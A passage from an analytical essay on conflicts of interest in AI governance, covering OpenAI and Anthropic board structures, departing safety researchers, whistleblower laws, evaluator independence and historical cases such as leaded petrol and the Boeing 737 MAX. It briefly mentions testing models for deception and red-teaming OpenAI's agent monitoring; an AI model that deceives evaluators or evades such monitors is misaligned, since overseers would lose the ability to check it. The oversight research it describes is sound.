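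The belief may still be true of one of them, and the race models above show that a firm can have good reason to stay in a race it dislikes. But the belief also makes slowing down look irresponsible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's prospectus as a plan to build AI that improves AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. On this reading, Anthropic will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

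Altman's email became public through a lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its non-profit mission for private gain. The case also revealed private notes that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, wrote in 2017. Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion, but also wrote that it would be wrong to take the non-profit away from Musk. OpenAI replied that Musk's side had quoted the notes out of context. The notes are evidence that Brockman was thinking about money, but not that money determined what he did.

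Former board members testified that Altman had misled them, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against Musk. The verdict resolved his legal claims, but it was not a finding that OpenAI's leaders acted from pure motives. Musk's own motives were mixed, since he owned a competitor.

### Who leaves, and what they may say

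A company can become less cautious even if nobody in it changes their mind. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, half of them cautious. If 30% of the cautious ones and 10% of the others leave each year, and the company does not replace them, the cautious share falls from half to about a third in three years. The people who remain may then sincerely report that most of their colleagues are comfortable with the company's plans.

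OpenAI has lost many of its prominent safety researchers. Jan Leike, who led its work on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, left the same week. Jacob Coxon later left Anthropic, so such departures are not limited to OpenAI.

It is harder to tell whether the departures made OpenAI less safe. People also leave for better offers, and outsiders rarely know what those who stayed believe. Leike joined Anthropic, so the industry did not lose his caution. But if cautious people gather at one developer, its rivals have fewer of them, and the least careful serious competitor can determine how dangerous a race is.

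OpenAI's contracts discouraged departing employees from warning the public. In May 2024 Vox reported that they had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecasting and governance researcher, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

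Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares, though his signature was on company documents that allowed it. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's shares. It dropped the terms for employees who leave in the future and released most former employees from them. Kokotajlo kept his equity. In July 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its own severance agreements contained similar promises, and said it would not enforce them.

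The terms show how a company can use equity to control people. Because of them, the lack of public criticism from former OpenAI employees before May 2024 is weak evidence that they had no criticisms. Since then, the companies can no longer make this particular threat, but former employees may still hold shares whose price would fall if they criticized the company, and many will want to work with their old colleagues again.

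### Who can overrule whom at OpenAI

OpenAI began as a non-profit and later set up a business under its control. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' profits. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake. It can still appoint and remove every director of the business, as Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public*.

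If OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommended against releasing a model that would earn billions of dollars, Altman, or someone he designates, could still approve the release. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee could overrule him and halt it, even if the model met all of OpenAI's own safety thresholds. An agreement with California's attorney general sets out this power. Delaware's attorney general added a condition that the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions.

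On paper, the safety staff can take an objection past the chief executive to the committee, but the committee has to learn of it in time and be willing to act. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" in that position. OpenAI has partly dealt with this overlap. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, as does Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

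The Harvard law professor Jesse Fried is more sceptical. He told Gioino that Altman had selected the current board and that its members were no more constrained than the 2023 directors. He also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if the structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public.

### Who can overrule whom at Anthropic

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control between two groups. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, the trust holds a special share that lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. In practice, this means four of the seven.

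The co-founders hold another special share through a company of their own. It carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. Public shareholders split the remaining 49.9%, no matter how many shares they buy, so they cannot outvote the founders as long as most founders agree on how to vote. Otherwise, the special share follows the public vote. Lichtenberg notes that the founders could give away 98% of their ordinary shares and still control 50.1% of the votes.

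The founders' share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in their company for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story. This would slow any takeover by outside investors of the seats that the trust does not fill. The trust's share has no expiry date.

If Anthropic's safety staff opposed a profitable release, the trustees could not veto it, because the company's prospectus gives them no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Executives would decide, and the board could overrule them, as any company's board can. But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such a question. The scaling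 policy requires the board and the trust to approve decisions that rely heavily on the danger from rivals, but this would not cover a release that executives justified in some other way.

If the board sided with management, the trust could replace the four directors it appoints. This might take too long to stop a release, and the trust may not always be free to do it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting, describes a further check on the trust. One of the four directors has a special status, and if the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse approval and put the question to an employee vote. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. Voting employees may well own shares whose value depends on the release. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders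 and employees together can overrule the trust.

The trust has a majority on the board only when all four of its seats are filled. In late October one was vacant, so the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three others. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that under the rules before the public offering, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If these two groups had disagreed over a release, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, would have had the deciding vote.

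| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who first decides on a release | The chief executive or someone he designates | Executives |
| Who can halt it | The Foundation's safety committee, by explicit right | The board, through its general authority over management |
| Who chooses the directors | The Foundation chooses all of them | The trust chooses four of seven, and the founders can normally choose three |
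| Main weakness in this case | Most Foundation directors also sit on the company's board | No outside body has an explicit veto over releases |

OpenAI has the clearer way to stop a release in this case. Anthropic is better protected against investors, who can neither remove the directors nor force a release. That protection helps if the founders want to be cautious and shareholders do not, but it helps much less if the founders want to release the model. They each have $20 billion at stake and believe strongly in the company's mission.

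Fried prefers Anthropic's structure for nearly the opposite reason. When he and Idan Reiter studied it before the public offering, a large majority of investors could dissolve the trust, and he thought this would stop the trustees from going too far. Outsiders could not easily examine this power because the trust agreement was unpublished. It might have prevented conflict between trustees and investors, but trustees who back down when investors object would do little to stop a release that investors want.

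Fried and Reiter's main warning is that guardians of a mission can end up damaging it. Their example is Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory by not renewing an Israeli licence. After boycotts and lawsuits, Unilever gave the licensee permanent rights to sell there, the outcome the directors had tried to prevent. Fried and Reiter count only three companies that have ever had such guardians (Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic), so the evidence for a pattern is suggestive at best.

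### When OpenAI's board used its power

OpenAI's non-profit board had nearly complete formal power over the business, and investors had no right to remove its directors. On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered jobs to OpenAI's staff, and nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to accept. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman, signed the employees' letter against the dismissal. Altman was back within days. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the new board.

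The directors could dismiss the chief executive, but they could not run the company without its staff. Employees had money at risk, because the crisis threatened a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. They may have revolted to protect that sale, but they may equally have done so because they trusted Altman or resented a board that had explained itself badly. The letter does not show which of these motives they had, and many employees probably had several.

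This was also not a clean test of safety against profit. Gioino cites reports that safety concerns played some part in the dismissal, but according to Stokel-Walker, a later independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to safety concerns. A board that had published strong evidence of a specific danger might have kept more of its staff.

The episode is still relevant to today's structures because the Foundation's right to replace every director gives it no more influence over employees than the old board had. The power to halt one release may be easier to use than the power to dismiss the chief executive, since employees would have to accept a delay rather than a new leader. Nobody will know how well the power to halt releases works until the committee uses it on something the company badly wants to sell.

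### Protection for employees who speak out

If the committees fail to act, an employee may be the only person who can tell anyone outside. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is the first American state law specifically protecting whistleblowers at frontier developers. It forbids retaliation against employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that prevent such reports, so a company could not block them with terms like OpenAI's old ones. The largest developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to directors every quarter.

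The act's protection is narrow. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which leaves out contractors and many of the engineers who might notice a problem first. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It does not protect someone who goes to the press. Other California employees can rely on the state's general law, which protects reports of illegal conduct, but some dangerous decisions may be legal.

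New York's RAISE Act, a law on AI safety frameworks signed in December 2025, has no whistleblower section. Its sponsors dropped one from an earlier draft, partly because New York's labour law already protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The labour law covers more kinds of worker than SB 53, including former employees and some contractors, but it doesn't require a special channel for reports about AI.

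The European Union's whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants, and in some circumstances, such as an imminent danger to the public, it protects people who disclose a breach publicly. The EU's AI Office also runs a confidential channel for reports. But the directive protects only reports of breaches of EU law, and a researcher in San Francisco would probably find it hard to enforce against an American employer.

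US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close some of these gaps. The bill would cover former employees and contractors, and would protect reports of serious dangers even where no law had been broken. It would bar employers from making staff sign away these rights, and offer reinstatement and double back pay to those who suffered retaliation.

Anthropic's stock market listing gives its employees some federal protection, because American securities law shields employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. That would cover an employee who believed that Anthropic had lied to investors about a model's dangers, but not one who thought the company had described the dangers accurately and was accepting them anyway.

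## Evaluators and researchers who depend on those they judge

Few employees will risk a career to report a danger, so regulators, investors and rival companies mostly learn about AI systems from tests and studies. Developers run many of these tests themselves. Outside evaluators run others, but they can examine an unreleased model only if its developer gives them access. In many industries, the company being examined also chooses and pays the examiner, and it can hire a different one the next year.

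This gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, as it did the garages and rating agencies described earlier. The results can mislead even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose a model is borderline and each of five evaluators independently has a 30% chance of judging it safe. If the developer must name one evaluator in advance and publish the verdict, it has a 30% chance of a favorable verdict. The chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, if it can consult all five in private and publish whichever verdict it prefers.

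Money can also determine which questions anyone studies, as it did for decades with leaded petrol.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that adding a little tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped knocking, a fault that wastes power and damages engines. Filling stations began selling leaded petrol in 1923. Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous, and workers who made the additive soon began to die. In October 1924 five men died and dozens more fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey.

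By then General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to study the exhaust fumes. The historians David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz found that the Bureau had agreed to submit its reports before publication for approval by the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation, which General Motors and Standard Oil had formed to sell the additive. Within days of the New Jersey deaths, the Bureau announced that it had found no sign of danger to the public.

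Ethyl suspended sales in 1925 while the Surgeon General, the federal government's chief public health doctor, set up a committee of experts. The committee had about seven months and examined 252 men. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked the government to fund further research. The government did not do so, and the industry paid for most of the research for about four decades.

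Much of that work came from Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati. Kehoe was Ethyl's medical adviser and ran the university's Kettering Laboratory, which Ethyl, General Motors and the chemical company DuPont had helped to found. At a government conference in 1925, he said that the industry would give up the additive if anyone showed that it was really dangerous. Until then, he argued, it should stay on sale. The environmental scientist Jerome Nriagu later named this rule the Kehoe paradigm. The rule might be reasonable if independent researchers were looking hard for harm, but here the companies selling the product paid for the research and profited as long as it found none.

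Kehoe found lead in people who had never worked with the additive, including villagers in rural Mexico. He concluded that some lead in the body was natural, and that people excreted it safely if they took in little enough. But the villagers used lead-glazed pottery, so they were a poor guide to what was natural. Kehoe may well have made this mistake in good faith, but few other laboratories had the money to correct it.

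Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, challenged Kehoe. He had used lead isotopes to measure the age of the Earth, and had to build an exceptionally clean laboratory because lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he argued that Americans typically carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead, and that Kehoe had confused what was common with what was harmless. Patterson and two colleagues later found that lead in Greenland's snow had risen more than 200-fold since ancient times, most steeply after 1940.

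The oil industry had funded some of Patterson's research, then stopped. In 1971 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, left him off its panel on lead in the air. He could continue his research because he also had government funding, originally for work on the age of rocks.

Patterson's evidence was only one of the reasons leaded petrol ended. From the 1975 model year, most new American cars had catalytic converters. Lead ruins these converters, so the cars' owners had to buy unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency also ordered refiners to cut lead to protect public health. Ethyl sued, and in 1976 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could act on a significant risk without first proving actual harm, which was the opposite of Kehoe's rule. Over the next four years, refiners roughly halved the lead they put into petrol, and the average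 lead level in Americans' blood fell by 37%. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it, stopped in 2021, 98 years after the first sale.

### What sponsorship does to research

Leaded petrol is an extreme case, but researchers have also measured the ordinary influence of sponsors, most thoroughly in medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) pooled comparisons of drug and device studies. Company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely than other studies to report favourable results and 34% more likely to reach favourable conclusions. They did no worse on standard checks of method, so the difference probably had another cause. Companies may have compared their drugs with weak alternatives or not published disappointing results.

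The gap was much wider for tobacco. *Why review articles on the health effects of passive smoking reach different conclusions* (Barnes and Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. It found that 94% of reviews by authors with links to the tobacco industry concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The industry may have sought out researchers who already doubted the danger, so these figures do not measure how many researchers changed their minds because of the money.

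AI researchers depend on companies partly because few others can afford to build the models. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), in *The growing influence of industry in AI research*, found that companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. A university researcher who wants to study such a model often needs the developer's permission, and may need its money or computing power too.

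Nobody seems to have measured how researchers' dependence on AI developers affects the findings of safety research. The most likely effect is on which subjects they study. A developer has an obvious reason to fund work on making its models follow instructions, but much less reason to fund work on whether it should build the next model.

### The Gujarat experiment

Better incentives can make examiners more honest. The best evidence is *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator.

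The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and a firm that filed a false report could lose the right to do audits. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, when a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors cannot have been taking all the measurements.

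The economists took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and, together with the regulator, randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and each plant had to use the auditor it got.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
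- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as within the legal limit, often only just within it. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to do this, a fall of 23 percentage points. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully at the plants under the new one, so the false reports came largely from the incentives rather than from a few bad firms. The auditors in the experiments described earlier favoured whoever had hired them, but in Gujarat, having someone else pay the auditors and regularly checking their work removed most of the false reports.

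About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mainly because the dirtiest ones had cleaned up. Those plants had the most to lose, since the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Other evidence from the study suggests that the second-year bonuses themselves helped. The economists also expect the parts to reinforce one another. Without checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Without random assignment, auditors could still win more work by being known as lenient. And if the fee were too low, even an honest auditor could not afford to take the readings.

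The study covers one kind of audit in one state, and under either system roughly three in ten plants filed no audit in any given year. It is still unusually strong evidence because it measured the reform's effects on both the auditors' reports and the pollution itself.

### How AI evaluators get access and money

AI evaluators depend on developers more for access than for fees. METR is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It says it has taken no money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but the companies give it extensive free use of their models. In August 2026, METR's *Updates* reported commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months.

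The UK AI Security Institute, one of METR's funders, is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government, but it has tested unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception, has also worked at developers' invitation. In 2025 it advised Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published this advice in its report on the finished model. Anthropic deserves some credit for that, but the public learned of the advice only because the company chose to disclose it.

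In a discussion of *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a commenter from SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, wrote that unless the government required such tests, it was "up to the individual labs" to arrange them. SecureBio now works for Anthropic, as does the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not own shares in the developer they examine or depend on it financially. But Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, and the two companies announced a joint business group in December 2025.

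The terms of access vary even for one evaluator. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes how, in the summer, a METR researcher and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examined OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out in November. By then six METR evaluators had also begun working inside Anthropic, as reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) and by the Ukrainian site InternetUA.

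| METR's work in 2026 | What the evaluators could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| Four companies, February to March | The companies' most capable internal models, the models' raw reasoning and other private information | No company could block the report, but each could remove its own private information or drop out silently |
| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August | Code, settings and documents, with about a dozen staff interviews | OpenAI's staff received a 61-page report, and the public received a shorter account ten weeks after the work ended |
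| AI research at Anthropic, October | Private evidence on how far AI speeds up the company's research | Anthropic could remove any private information, but METR could disclose that it had |
| Team inside Anthropic, from October | Internal tools, through company laptops and in company offices | Anthropic has no veto and can remove only narrow categories, such as customer data, and METR may criticise the cuts |

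The right to drop out silently is the most troubling of these terms. When four companies appear in a report, readers cannot tell whether a fifth left because the findings were going against it. In the invented example above, this kind of privacy raises the chance of good news from 30% to 83%.

METR was candid about less obvious effects. It wrote that its need for "strong working relationships" with companies influenced which cuts it resisted. It sometimes left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Careful evaluators drop weak claims, but a report becomes too favourable if they hold criticism to a stricter standard than praise. Developers also need comparisons to decide whether to trust their rivals.

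Deep access still reveals things the public would not otherwise learn. At OpenAI, the evaluators could read the monitoring system's code instead of relying on the company's description. At Anthropic, METR read the private version of the August risk report. Brinsa points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that in that version the company wrote that "it seems plausible" that it had already passed the doubling it publicly said it had not reached.

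For the November assessment, however, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers received METR's conclusions and a description of what was missing. They could not check the reasoning, so they had to decide how much to trust METR.

### The dispute over METR

In September 2026 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, alleged that METR was entangled with Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks was not neutral, having accused Anthropic a year earlier of stirring up fear to get regulation that suited it. But people outside politics have made similar criticisms. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) says flatly that it is not.

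Gyges draws partly on METR's disclosures that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also argues that METR's roughly 35 employees are too few to check a company with thousands, and that free use of models is a form of payment because the companies sell that use.

According to Gyges, the main backers of Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work, are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving funded the organisation that METR split off from in 2023, and a RAND programme that later gave METR $10 million. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the RAND money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

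METR's list of supporters is some evidence for the charge. It includes Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Schmidt also invested in it. METR bans donations from employees of frontier developers but not from the developers' investors.

METR has addressed part of the criticism. It promises to disclose any conflict of interest that it cannot remove, and its supporters also include the British government and the Pew Charitable Trusts, so it does not appear to rely on any one donor. But outsiders may not be able to see everything, because METR sorts information, including details of its funding and its relationships with companies, into six levels of confidentiality (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026).

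METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than its policies are. It publicly criticised Anthropic's August report and described its own compromises in detail. An organisation that wanted to flatter Anthropic is unlikely to have done either. The reply is weakest on access, because Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes, and a wider range of donors would not change that.

Part of the dispute is about what METR is for. Dario Amodei has compared evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But bank supervisors have legal authority that METR lacks. An earlier notice, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, stated that METR had not intended to claim "to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability". METR can be a good source of information about Anthropic without being able to restrain the company.

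### Repairs, and what Gujarat suggests about them

Several groups want to make AI evaluation more like auditing. Miles Brundage, who worked with Askell and Hadfield on the 2019 paper about cooperation, launched one of them, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), in January 2026. AVERI works on standards for auditors but does not audit companies itself. It proposes four levels of assurance, from limited outside testing to checks rigorous enough to support a treaty. It faces the funding problem too, and has accepted donations from employees of frontier developers, which METR refuses.

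The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has published a standard for independence called AEF-1. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, identifies several gaps in it. The standard can miss an evaluator who recently worked for the company being evaluated or has a job offer from it, and it lets an evaluator's donors keep their stakes in AI companies secret. Better drafting could close these gaps, but Bak-Coleman argues that the standard cannot stop a company from using future access to pressure evaluators. The Gujarat results support this. Auditors there had to meet detailed standards before the experiment began, and more than a quarter of their audits were still false.

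Pooled fees would help evaluators that now rely on payments from developers. A public body could collect the money, perhaps in proportion to the computing power each developer uses, and pay the evaluators. This would help METR less, since it takes no fees, unless the pool also paid for the model access METR now gets free. The pool would also have to pay evaluators enough. Gujarat's pool paid nearly twice the usual price, and the economists thought some increase was probably necessary to get the work done.

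Random assignment would be harder to copy. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and few developers build them. An evaluator would soon be assigned to the same company again, and might still hope for a job there. Even so, if a regulator chose the evaluators, at random or otherwise, a developer could no longer reward a lenient one with the next assignment.

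Repeat checks may be the easiest part to adopt. A second team could rerun a sample of the first team's tests on the same version of a model, and a regulator could give more work to evaluators whose results were reproduced. The checkers in Gujarat never competed for the same audits, and a public body such as the UK AI Security Institute could do the rechecking for AI. But agreement between two AI evaluators would be weaker evidence than agreement between two pollution readings, because both teams might use a test that misses the danger. A second team also cannot check a forecast of catastrophe by repeating a measurement.

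A legal right of access is the most direct way to reduce the power developers have over evaluators. If a developer could neither shut an evaluator out nor quietly withdraw from an assessment, the evaluator would have less to fear from criticising it. The law could also let an independent official read whatever the company removed from a report. But access alone did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest. The state already required plants to be audited or face closure, and the auditors who filed false reports were able to visit the plants. AI evaluators therefore probably need both a right of access and changes in who chooses them, pays them and checks their work.

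Gujarat also had a regulator willing to punish. Between 2008 and 2011, after its own inspections, it took 4,269 actions against plants in the study, ranging from warning letters to orders cutting off their electricity. The plants had reason to expect it to act on honest audits too. AI developers will have the same reason to respond to an honest evaluation only if they expect a government to act on it.

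## Governments that promote, buy from and regulate the same industry

A government that acts on an unfavorable safety evaluation may hurt an industry it wants to succeed. The United States helps its AI companies compete with foreign rivals, buys their products for its armed forces, and in August 2025 took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. It is also better placed than any other government to restrain the leading developers. Officials with all these roles can come to serve the industry at the public's expense even if no one bribes them.

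### Four channels of regulatory capture

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They define regulatory capture as policy that goes against the public interest and results from the industry's influence on policymakers. This definition excludes bad policies that officials thought up by themselves and good policies that companies asked for.

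The study lists 15 mechanisms of influence. Most of them work through money, information, careers or a shared outlook.

| Channel | How it works | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Donations and gifts reward helpful officials or help friendly candidates to win | In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz promised to support candidates who opposed "misguided regulatory policy" |
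| Information | Officials depend on companies for facts, and companies influence which questions come up | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models |
| Careers | Officials may hope for jobs in the industry, and companies hire people who know the officials | A top aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic leader of the Senate, went to work for Microsoft |
| Shared outlook | Officials admire executives, mix with them and start to see problems as they do | Some politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |

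The experts worried most about influence through information. In 15 of the 17 interviews, they named agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and how they frame it, as an important mechanism, and in 13 they named direct advocacy. Only four experts named donations and gifts, but the interviews took place before AI companies and investors set up their large election funds.

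Most of the experts did not think that the industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation to gain an advantage over competitors. Some later research reaches more alarming conclusions. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) describes the influence of AI companies as a growing threat to the rule of law.

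### How to tell capture from honest agreement

An official may agree with a company because the company has captured the official or because the company is right. A donation before a favourable vote does not prove capture, because donors also give to politicians who already agree with them.

Some evidence is stronger. If an official overrules the agency's specialists after a company complains, and there are no new facts, the official is probably responding to the company. An agency that hides a finding because it would embarrass the industry has put the industry ahead of the agency's purpose. Researchers can also compare officials who have ties to an industry with similar officials who have none. An agency that often decides against companies on questions worth a lot of money to them is probably not captured. Two older technologies provide examples of some of this evidence.

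### The Atomic Energy Commission

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the five commissioners of the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both encouraging private nuclear power and protecting the public from its hazards.

In 1957 a study for the commission estimated that a severe accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people. A few years later the commission asked researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the study for the bigger reactors that companies were planning. The new estimates were much worse, and the commission did not publish them. They became public only in 1973.

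The conflict also affected safety research. The division that ran it also developed new reactors, and its director, Milton Shaw, gave priority to a new design called the breeder. Around 1970, small-scale tests in Idaho suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating core. At public hearings that began in 1972, some of the commission's own experts testified that they had doubts about emergency cooling, and critics accused the experts' superiors of ignoring them.

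In 1974 Congress abolished the commission. A new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety the following January, and a separate agency took over research and development.

The split did not change attitudes at once, partly because the new regulator inherited the old one's regulatory staff. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, a presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional philosophy still influenced regulation. More recently, critics have accused the regulator of regulating too restrictively. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power. A regulator with no responsibility for an industry's success may give too little weight to the industry's benefits.

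### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling airliner with more efficient engines. American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered hundreds of Airbus aircraft the following July. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but it chose the quicker and cheaper option of putting larger engines on the 737, which first flew in 1967.

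The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down and relied on a single sensor at a time. The final report of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, published in September 2020, found that Boeing had a strong reason to play down MCAS, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training for pilots.

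The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, had long let Boeing employees do much of the certification work. These employees were meant to represent the FAA, but Boeing paid them. In a 2016 Boeing survey that the House committee obtained, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. The committee also found that Boeing had not told the FAA about a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic.

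A separate review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about MCAS to judge it properly. MAX aircraft crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. After the first crash, FAA staff estimated that without a fix the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA issued a warning to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying.

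Competition from Airbus gave Boeing a reason to hurry, and delegation brought that pressure into the certification process. The House committee also described FAA managers siding with Boeing against their own specialists, including in a dispute over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine debris, which is more telling evidence of capture. But an expert committee appointed by the US Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that delegation was generally sound, and the FAA had too few engineers to do all the work itself.

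AI regulators would face the same shortage. Dario Amodei has proposed "an FAA for AI", a federal agency that could block the release of a model. The FAA is a good precedent for strong legal powers, but it lacked the information to use them well with the Boeing 737 MAX.

### Lobbying

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, roughly as much as in earlier years. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

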